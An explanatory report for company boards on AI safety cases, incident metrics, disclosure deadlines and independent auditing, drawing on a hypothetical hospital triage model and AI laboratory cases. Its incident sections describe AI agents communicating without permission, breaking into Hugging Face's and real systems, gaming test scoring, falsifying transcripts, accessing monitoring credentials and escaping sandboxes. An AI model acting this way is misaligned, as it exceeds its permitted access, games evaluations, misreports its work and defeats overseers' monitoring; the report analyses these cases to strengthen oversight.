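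*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, offers a pattern for arguing that a model cannot carry out serious cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues object that it gives evidence but no argument for one of its claims, that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Their complaint is fair, because even if a model fails fifty hacking tests, someone still has to explain why those tests cover the attacks that matter.

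A developer whose model is capable of the harm can argue instead that safeguards will prevent it. That argument holds only where the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap that readers of the company's general policy would not have guessed. Assumptions about the setting can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes hacking tests that the company ran in what everyone took to be a simulation without internet access. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, and in four cases they broke into real systems.

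The third argument is that the model could do the harm but can be trusted not to. It is the hardest to support because a model may recognize when it is being tested and behave differently. A developer can combine arguments so that if one fails, another may still hold, unless the same mistake undermines both. Anthropic, for example, was not certain that Fable 5.1 fell short of its threshold for novel biological weapons, so it kept the previous model's safeguards in place.

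The hospital may need a safety case from an AI laboratory as well as its own. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried to build a safety case for a fictional robot maker that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. They concluded that customers would benefit from a safety case for the general-purpose model inside such a product, and that developers do not supply one. If the triage supplier built its software on another company's model, the hospital's safety case is missing the part that covers that model, and the directors should expect to see this gap identified.

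### Anthropic's risk reports and what METR disputed

Anthropic's risk reports are among the most complete published arguments that particular AI models are safe enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has reviewed several of them. It usually agreed with their conclusions but disputed the reasoning behind them.

The first was a pilot in October 2025, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 taking actions on their own that contributed to a later catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the company extended this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Alongside the report, Anthropic published METR's review and another by its own stress-testing team. The company largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern.

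Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 the same rating in February 2026. METR (2026) agreed with the rating but thought several of the supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly disputed how sensitive the behavioural tests were, because they had missed some minor misbehaviour and might have missed more. The model's awareness of being tested could also have weakened the results. METR said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

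Another report that month covered the risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic also rated this risk very low, based partly on an internal survey about how staff used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and question wording, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests.

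That distinction matters to a board because managers can reach the right answer by poor reasoning. If the directors approve the reasoning along with the answer, managers will use it again on a model for which the answer is wrong. This might happen soon. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's report did not apply to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

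In its August 2026 report, Anthropic made eight claims about the danger of models misbehaving in high-stakes settings. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably could not misbehave seriously without leaving signs. Much else depends on this claim, because finding no signs of misbehaviour is reassuring only if misbehaviour would have left them. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that the claim may be wrong.

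METR then examined the section on automated research, with access to a private version of the report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A director told only that the risk was low would not know that the threshold might have been crossed.

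Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, doubts that checking such arguments is the best use of outsiders' time. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She would rather have outside researchers form their own hypotheses and publish the evidence. She is probably right about catastrophic risk, which nobody has a settled way to measure. The hospital has less excuse for vague claims, because it can count missed emergencies.

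### The Nimrod case that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage with no automatic fire suppression. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before with a team from the Ministry of Defence. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), the report of the official inquiry, records that the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

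London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the inquiry's verdict that the Nimrod safety case, which took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, was "a lamentable job from start to finish". Those involved widely assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how this assumption shaped the work. The team was asked to demonstrate from old design records that the aircraft was safe, and nobody was asked to look for gaps in its safety.

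Once people take the conclusion for granted, an unresolved hazard looks like unfinished paperwork. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that 40% of the risks in the Nimrod safety case were not closed off or properly mitigated, including the fatal one. Officials signed off the case during a PowerPoint session. The engineers and other staff at the aircraft's home base had no part in writing it, and very few knew it existed.

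Thirty years of flying was evidence, but it came from when the aircraft was younger and the air force used it less heavily. METR's reliance on a few incident-free weeks has a similar weakness, because a short clean record is stronger evidence against frequent harm than against rare sabotage. METR at least disclosed how much that record influenced its judgement, so a reader can give it less weight.

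The hospital could easily repeat the Nimrod mistake. If it signed the contract first and then hired a consultant to write the safety case, the consultant would know which answer the hospital needed. The nurses might not hear of the "nurse override" claim until after a patient had died.

### Remedies, and thin evidence that they work

Haddon-Cave still regards safety cases as invaluable. He recommended that they be short, easy to understand and written in-house, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, but according to Feakins and colleagues, the ministry rejected the new name.

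Other remedies concern the safety case's argument rather than its length. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer whose work Haddon-Cave recommends, observed that a good case needs one person skilled at building it and another skilled at attacking it, and that the second is too often missing. A board can fill this gap by appointing someone to challenge the case. The hospital's head of emergency nursing is a candidate, having doubted that the supplier's test reflected a night shift. Someone with a sincere doubt will probably press it harder than a colleague assigned the job by rota.

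*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a standard record for each objection that could defeat the argument. The record includes the reason for raising the objection, how serious it is, and the reasons for any later decision to dismiss it. Those last reasons would have been useful for the Nimrod, because a reader could have asked why anyone thought it acceptable to leave the fatal hazard open.

Barrett and colleagues want the decision-maker to show that they personally understand the safety case. The decision-maker would have to explain it, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it, and also state what they do not understand. This requirement is a response to the danger that AI can now write a coherent safety case that no human has thought through.

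Nobody appears to have shown that any of these remedies prevents accidents. Barrett and colleagues devised tests of understanding but did not try them on anyone. The most encouraging evidence, though modest, is that METR's objections uncovered a miscounted survey answer and several weak claims, and that METR expected Anthropic to revise the report in response. Open challenge can therefore improve a document, but whether it makes the system safer depends on what the company does next.

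### Whether to put a number on confidence

Directors may want to know how confident the authors are, and a percentage looks more honest than an adjective. There is good reason to ask for one, because it commits the authors to a specific figure and shows how doubts accumulate. Suppose the hospital's managers are 90% confident in each of the three supporting claims. If their doubts are unrelated, the chance that all three claims hold is 0.9³, or about 73%. However the doubts are related, the chance must lie between 70% and 90%, so a manager who reports 90% confidence overall has chosen the most favourable figure.

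A one-word rating can also blur the size of a risk with the uncertainty of the estimate. The Next Web reports that Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" to reflect its uncertainty, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic could have separated the two by giving one number for the risk and another for its uncertainty.

The argument against using numbers is that, for an opaque model, there may be no evidence to support them. Engineers can give a failure rate for a valve because thousands of identical valves have been in service for years, but the next version of an AI model may fail in new ways. Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for advanced AI. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate confidence figures to create an illusion of rigour. METR criticised the staff survey partly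 because well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

Very small risk estimates deserve the most suspicion. Suppose a laboratory argues that its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster this year, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake and the true risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about 11 in a million. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the original estimate would barely change the total.

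The hospital should give a number and a range for each thing it can count, such as missed emergencies, overrides and nursing hours. It can include a statistical bound on the model's miss rate, as long as readers remember that the bound leaves out the chance that nurses have no time. A rough range is enough for confidence in the whole argument if the hospital also explains what it is least sure of and what finding would change its mind. "70% to 90%, mainly because we have not watched a winter night shift" is more useful to a director than "87%".

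### What a director can test

The easiest thing for a board to check is whether the setting described in the safety case matches how the hospital uses the model. If the case covers adults at three sites and the model now also sorts children at a fourth, the case doesn't cover that new use. The model's version number should also match the one in the case. These checks require no technical knowledge, and they catch the common error of relying on an old safety case for a new use.

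Assumptions take more effort to test. A director could ask which assumption would do the most damage if it were false, who last checked it and how. For the triage model, that assumption is the nurses' three minutes, which a director can check by going to watch. Tony Gibson's case showed that it isn't enough to reply that the procedure requires it.

The board should hear the strongest objection in person from the person who holds it, before hearing the reply. If the people who wrote the case say there are no serious objections, the directors should send it back. They can also ask what would have happened if the analysis had found the system not safe enough. The Ministry of Defence procedure for safety cases has a section on what to do then. If the hospital's managers had never considered that possibility, they were probably writing up a decision they had already made.

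Every safety case also needs expiry conditions. For the hospital, these might be a new version of the model, a cut in nursing posts, two missed emergencies of the same kind, or the passing of 12 months. A laboratory should add any marked rise in the model's ability and any behaviour that the tests did not predict. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that the most concerning behaviour of Mythos Preview emerged only in monitored use inside Anthropic, after the initial checks, and recommends authorising a model repeatedly rather than once. Someone must also know what happens when a case expires. If the hospital plans to return to sorting patients without the model, it must keep enough nurses who regularly practise this.

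Finally, the safety case needs one accountable owner. With the Nimrod, the manufacturer, the ministry's team and the independent adviser could each assume that someone else had done the thinking. A director can test the owner of the hospital's case by asking for an explanation without slides and a prediction, such as how often nurses will overrule the model next month, then checking the prediction at the next meeting. The director should also ask whether the owner can switch the model off immediately, because an owner who needs permission from the executive who bought it is the wrong person for the role.

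## What incidents and near misses show

Once the hospital group's triage model is in use, staff can collect evidence that no test could provide, because real patients now depend on its rankings. Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as patients who collapsed after the model ranked them as routine. Lead indicators, which come before any harm, might include the share of night shifts with too few nurses to recheck rankings, or the time since anyone last tested the rule that sends patients with low oxygen straight to a nurse.

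A patient's collapse in the waiting room is hard to dispute, but the hospital learns of it too late to protect that patient, and in a good hospital such collapses are too rare to reveal a trend. Staffing figures are available every week, but they help only if they are connected to harm. A manager could report that every nurse had completed a course on the model, yet patients might be no safer. Near misses are useful partly because they usually outnumber injuries.

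### Six missed emergencies

Suppose staff report six missed emergencies in the model's first year. (All the hospital's figures are invented.) To interpret that count, the board needs to know the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for the error to occur. The model can miss an emergency only when a patient has one, so the right number to divide by is the 20,000 patients who had emergencies, which gives a rate of 0.03%. A manager who divided by all 200,000 patients would report a rate ten times lower, 0.003%.

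The same applies when directors compare sites. If the main hospital treated 16,000 emergencies and missed four, while a smaller one treated 4,000 and missed two, the smaller hospital's miss rate was twice as high despite its lower count. That difference could be due to chance, because if both hospitals were equally safe, two or more of the six misses would still occur at the smaller one about a third of the time.

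The total of six is also partly luck. If misses occur independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events. Any underlying rate from about 2.2 to 13.1 reports a year (the 95% confidence interval) could then plausibly explain a count of six. At a rate of 2.2, the hospital would have a 2.5% chance of seeing six or more reports, and at 13.1 it would have a 2.5% chance of seeing six or fewer.

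Suppose staff report three misses the following year, down from six, and a manager tells the board that the model's errors have halved. If the underlying rate had not changed, a fall at least that large would still happen about one time in four, given nine misses over the two years. The directors should wait for more data before concluding that the model has improved.

### Planting errors to see who finds them

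Staff can report only the misses they notice. To estimate how many they overlook, a quality manager slips 40 invented records of missed emergencies into the files that staff review, and staff catch 30 of them, or 75%. If they notice real misses at the same rate, the best estimate of the true number is 8, which is the six they reported divided by 0.75. A 75% rate would be respectable, since the US health department's inspector general found that hospitals' systems had missed about half of known harm events.

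With only forty records, the 75% is uncertain, and its 95% interval runs from about 59% to 87%. That would put the number of misses between about seven and ten. Combining the extremes of both intervals gives an underlying rate of about 2.5 to 22 misses a year. This range is wider than a true 95% interval because it assumes both figures are at the ends of their intervals at once. Still, the hospital's safety case allowed no more than 20 patients a year, so the board cannot be quite sure that the group is within its own limit, even though six is well below it. Planting 400 records would make the 75% much more precise, but it would not reduce the larger uncertainty, which comes from the small count of six.

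Planting more records would not help either if planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. The person who invents a missed emergency knows what one looks like and will probably write a clear record with all the vital signs. A real miss may leave a few hurried notes and a collapse that everyone blames on asthma. Staff may also be more alert if they know a test is under way, and a nurse has no reason to hide an invented mistake. If staff catch only 30% of real misses, the same six reports would mean 20 missed patients.

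Aircraft makers have a similar problem with debris that workers leave inside aircraft. Boeing's "Gold Coin" programme planted debris on aircraft for people to find. According to Zurn, managers told the board's safety committee in June 2022 that they were expanding the programme to strengthen inspections. The directors also received figures for debris found per aircraft. Those figures adjust for the number of aircraft, but a director would need the Gold Coin results to interpret them, because inspectors who find only half of the planted items may well be missing half of the real debris.

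The hospital can make its own test harder by copying planted records from real misses that came to light in another way, such as a complaint from a family. It can also compare staff reports with a separate search for misses. Suppose staff reported six missed emergencies, and a search of intensive-care admissions finds eight, four of which staff had already reported. If staff reported the same share of all misses as they did of those found by the search, which was half, this suggests a total of 6 ÷ 0.5 = 12. The two lists contain ten different patients, so the earlier estimate of eight was too low. The estimate of 12 may also be too low, because the most dramatic cases are likely to appear on both lists, and a patient who went home and died there may appear on neither.

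### When the number of reports falls

In December 2023 Boeing's safety committee received an update showing that employees had made fewer reports through the Speak Up channel than in 2022. The fall could have meant the factories had fewer problems, or that workers had stopped believing anyone would act on a report. The directors could not tell which from the count alone. Tony Gibson's board had faced a similar doubt about its own incident table.

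Directors can check other figures that should have moved in the same direction. If the hospital's staff report half as many near misses, but just as many patients go from the waiting room to intensive care, near misses are probably going unreported. If the whole drop is at one site and followed the arrival of a new manager, someone should talk to the nurses there. Repeating the planted-record test would also help, because a fall from 30 out of 40 to 18 would show that staff were noticing fewer of the planted records or reporting fewer of those they noticed.

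A rise in reported incidents can be just as misleading. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed one serious attack by its AI agents in July 2026 and has since acknowledged dozens more incidents. Some involved government websites, and in others agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images. Many of these incidents had happened earlier, and the company found them after it began searching its records much harder. If a board punished managers for the higher number, it would discourage them from looking for incidents.

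### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, has the exposure data that the hospital lacks. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Injury crashes are common enough that luck is very unlikely to explain such a large gap over that distance. The remaining doubts are about the comparison, which Waymo made itself and which depends on matching its cars with people who drive on similar roads.

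The same mileage supports much weaker conclusions about deaths. American traffic averages a little over one death per 100 million miles, or about three over the distance Waymo has driven. Even zero deaths in 270 million miles would barely be enough to show that a car's death rate was below average.

Some failures do not appear in crash statistics. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix.

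The 82% figure can still be right, because most of those miles involved ordinary driving, and a car can be very good at that and still mishandle a closed road. Similarly, a hospital's model could miss few emergencies overall and still fail whenever a computer fault wipes out the oxygen readings. Directors need both the overall rate and a list of the unusual cases, including those in which nobody was hurt.

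### The attack on Hugging Face

A single unusual incident can matter more than any incident rate. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack software when the models, working as agents, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer OpenAI technical report date the events and give some indication of who noticed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the number of agents.

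| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents that were supposed to work alone during training left notes for each other on a shared internal service. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of this activity around the end of the period |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual activity during a hacking test | On-call staff traced it to agents using the service as a message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop |
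| 4–7 July | The agents' activity knocked out the service. Staff found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and added protections. Tests resumed on 7 July | Security staff, but the leaders responsible for the response did not grasp that agents had been communicating |
| 8–13 July | About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which reached its production systems on 11 July | No one at OpenAI, as far as its account shows |
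| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected | OpenAI's staff knew about the attack but not its source |
| 19–21 July | A security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Security staff, then executives |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's systems. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

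METR investigated with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigation did not cover the company's response. METR can therefore explain much about what the agents did, but not why staff let the test continue in June.

The two accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them mainly as trying to cheat by finding the answers online. METR thinks they could already work out the answers and attacked mostly to learn how the test would be scored, so that the scorer would not notice how they had done it. If METR is right, hiding the answers better would not prevent a similar attack.

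METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Investigators of AI incidents therefore need to check whether the model altered the records, which air accident investigators do not normally have to do with a flight recorder. A laboratory's directors should ask whether the records behind an incident report were kept where the model could not access them.

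### Warnings that nobody was counting

OpenAI had data from which it could have built several lead indicators. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and OpenAI found that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Some of the 198 may have been impossible. Agents given impossible tasks tended to keep trying, by increasingly risky means, so the share of such tasks in a test could have served as a warning. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the model that led the attack and found that cheating and unauthorised communication had both become more common as training went on.

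OpenAI already had software that checks models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not using it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. This estimate is plausible but somewhat generous, because engineers improved the software after learning what to look for. A fairer trial would be whether it catches a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has yet described.

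### What staff, executives and directors knew

One team saw the unauthorised activity more than six weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face, and the staff on call in June knew about the message board. An anonymous employee said in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) that related incidents had been "happening for a while" inside the company, and that it did not by default monitor models during evaluation.

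There is less evidence about what executives knew. OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the outage in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But the New York Times reported in September that two employees had emailed top executives months before the attack with concerns that nobody was properly monitoring new models during tests (passage reproduced in Marcus, 2026, *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*). According to messages seen by the Times, executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The emails were about monitoring in general, so they do not show that any executive knew about the escapes in May.

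According to OpenAI's technical report, its teams regularly updated "executive leadership" once the company understood the scale of the attack. The public record does not appear to show when the board, or the Safety and Security Committee that can halt a release, first heard about any of this. It also does not show whether the directors had ever asked which tests ran without monitoring.

Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, thinks the board should be liable if it leaves the managers in place. A Delaware court would first need to know what the directors had heard. If the team that made the May observation never passed it on, the directors could not have consciously ignored it, but they would find it harder to explain why OpenAI had no reliable way to report it upwards. Investigators may find out more, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company and other states have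 asked it to preserve documents.

### A second escape in September

OpenAI paused some of its training for about two weeks after the July attack and announced new security measures on 18 August. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access sent queries to a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

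In August the company had said that, for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. If this alert belonged in that category, the run continued far beyond the limit. The response to the alert failed even though the new monitoring had worked. As with the planted debris in the Boeing case, a board could have asked someone to trigger a false alarm without warning the staff on duty, and time the shutdown.

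OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models again. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* dates the restart to 1 October, after an 11-day pause. The company announced on 23 October that it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

By September the directors almost certainly knew of the danger, and the July attack was similar enough to the new escape to count as a warning of it. Even so, a claim of bad faith would be difficult, because the company had stopped training and strengthened its controls. A prosecutor under a law like New Zealand's could ask the more awkward question of whether a reasonable officer would have had someone test the shutdown before training restarted.

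### Deadlines, and when the clock starts

On 16 September, four days before the second escape, OpenAI disclosed six other incidents, the oldest from the previous October, and set itself targets for reporting future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the new procedure. Any employee can flag a case and, if colleagues decide against disclosing it, appeal to senior leadership, though that is not the same as reaching the board. The company published its account of the second escape the following Friday, five working days later, meeting its shortest target.

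The targets are voluntary. The laws and code in the table set deadlines for telling officials, and they count calendar days.

| Rule | Deadline |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's targets for telling the public | 6 business days if a case is ready to disclose, 12 if it needs a minor investigation, longer for complex cases |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
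| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU code for models with systemic risk | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| EU rules on high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Generally 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents |

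These deadlines matter only if an incident qualifies. Booth reports that neither American law would have compelled OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face attack, because their thresholds are so high. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, says the version legislators first passed would have required disclosure. California's definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue about whether falsified transcripts meet that standard. Europe's rules may not cover a research model that OpenAI used only internally, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

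The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst. Both a log and a disclosure target depend on staff being willing to speak. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that all three signed a letter saying the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak". OpenAI says they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and it has not linked the dismissals to METR or the incident. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but in either case OpenAI's directors should be cautious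 about treating a fall in staff reports this winter as good news, because staff may be afraid to make them.

A company that is slow to recognise an incident can also meet every deadline, because the time allowed is counted from when it recognises the incident. OpenAI went public two days after the alert of 19 July, sooner than any law in the table would have required. That was 56 days after agents first reached the internet without permission, which one of its teams had noticed at about the time it happened.

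A board should therefore ask how long it took someone to recognise a problem after its first sign, and how long it then took to tell the directors. Boeing's 24-hour target for telling its directors covered only the second interval. For the man with asthma, the first sign was his collapse in the waiting room. If a reviewer took three months to connect the collapse with the model's ranking and told the board the next morning, the hospital could truthfully report that it had informed the directors within a day, although the model had kept sorting patients the same way for those three months.

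## Who can check management's account independently

The hospital's managers would supply the dates for both delays, the test results, the safety case and the count of missed emergencies. A director who wants to check any of this has to ask someone who doesn't report to those managers.

### Owners, monitors and internal audit

Large organisations commonly divide responsibility for a risk among three groups. The IIA, a professional body for internal auditors, calls this the Three Lines Model. As the Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors describes it, operational managers own a risk and control it day to day, teams such as compliance and quality monitor how well they control it, and internal audit provides independent assurance. The table shows one way to apply this to AI.

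| Role | At the hospital | At an AI laboratory | Reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own the risk | The emergency department, which uses the triage model | Research and product teams, which build and release models | An operating executive, then the chief executive |
| Monitor the risk | The patient-safety team, which sets the tests and counts missed emergencies | Safety testers and risk staff | A different executive, such as the chief medical officer or chief risk officer, who can go directly to a board committee |
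| Audit both groups | Internal audit | Internal audit | The board's audit committee, and the chief executive only for office administration |

The audit committee should appoint the head of internal audit and approve the internal audit budget. If the chief executive controlled both, the auditors would have a reason to go easy on projects the chief executive favours. The IIA updated its statement on the model in July 2026, and IIA Netherlands' *Statements of Position* (2026) notes that the update highlights the head of audit's coordinating role. Without coordination, each group may assume that another has checked the night shift.

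Internal auditors can find a serious fault without understanding a model's weights. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people with biological and chemical weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors gave feedback on the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access through these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had turned off the blocking and the logging, so nobody could find the gap later without going back to the raw transcripts. An auditor could have found it by sending one request that the filters should block through a contractor's account and checking whether it was blocked.

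### Why one executive should not control everything

Suppose the hospital's chief operating officer chose the triage model and promised the board shorter queues. If the same person also runs the tests and writes the board paper, they decide whether to leave out patients with missing readings, what counts as a miss, and whether the seven misses in the four-week trial appear on the first page or in an appendix. They could defend each decision honestly, but the person with the most to lose from a bad result would be making every close call. At Star Entertainment, one executive's control over a board paper was enough to keep Suncity out of it.

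The chief operating officer could keep control of the model while the chief medical officer takes over the tests and the pass mark. The chief medical officer would also write a page of the board paper that the chief operating officer can respond to but not edit. However, separate testers will miss things that the people who run the model would have caught, because those people usually know it best. A small hospital may not have enough staff for three groups, but it could at least give the testing to one person outside the emergency department who can telephone a non-executive.

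### Outside checkers and their terms

An AI developer's board can look to four kinds of outsider.

| Checker | Access | Who pays | Time | Who controls publication | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute, such as the UK's AISI | Voluntary; can include unreleased models with safeguards off | Taxpayers | Before release, and sometimes after it | Mostly the institute, though sensitive details stay private | None guaranteed |
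| Evaluation organisation, such as METR | Ranges from queries alone to internal documents and staff interviews | Donors, with free computing from the developers | Recent investigations: six days on site, or eight weeks | The developer can usually redact | Usually through managers |
| Auditor under Illinois law, from 2028 | Whatever a yearly compliance audit needs | The developer | Once a year | The developer publishes a redacted copy | Up to the developer |
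| The board's own adviser | Whatever the directors tell managers to hand over | The company, on the board's instructions | As long as the board will wait | The board | Direct |

AISI does not rely on developers for income, and its July 2026 test of Mythos 5 revealed very important behaviour. But it cannot require developers to give it access to a model. According to eWeek, Anthropic withheld one Claude model from the institute's pre-release testing in 2026, although AISI tested an early version of Mythos 5.2.

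The terms of METR's engagements have varied widely. Before Mythos 5 came out in June 2026, METR (2026) could query the model and received a little extra information from Anthropic. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed. METR had too few hard tasks to find the limit of the model's ability, but it judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks.

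METR had seen much more in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and private information about how they monitored AI at work. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, but each could remove private information about itself, and any of them could have dropped out partway through without the public knowing. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its judgements, including how hard it resisted redactions.

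For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI first planned to give METR's team two days on site, then invited it back twice after METR raised questions about the data. METR used roughly $400,000 of free computing credit. It could not run the internal model most responsible for the attack, and it had so much to read that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents it calls "often-unreliable". METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts and interview staff. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months.

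Anthropic has since agreed to something closer to that. METR is to investigate the four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, though the two sides can extend it, and it allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its own search had missed, and the fourth break-in was among them. The outside check had evidently helped before METR had read anything. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

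### What the public version leaves out

Reviewers with better access may still have to withhold more from the public. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. METR had far deeper access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) therefore gives the main conclusions with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell how much is missing.

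OpenAI's directors could ask for METR's private report, which contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 of them because it wanted to protect its intellectual property, but that is no reason to withhold the rest from its own directors. The directors could also ask for an hour with the investigators without managers in the room.

Boards could also hire their own adviser, but those of AI companies have made little visible use of this option. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust may ask for an outside review of the company's risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the Trust did not do so for the August report and suggests that it should next time. A private adviser would not increase public confidence, but is the only one of the four whose client is the board.

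### Plans for auditing advanced AI

In early December 2026, the White House published deadlines agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each company will form an internal safety-monitoring team and hire an external auditor by 31 December (Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By the end of January, each will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish, so a committee could meet before its auditor has found anything. Avani Desai, whose firm sells AI assessments, had already complained of a "giant loophole" in the underlying accord and asked who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*).

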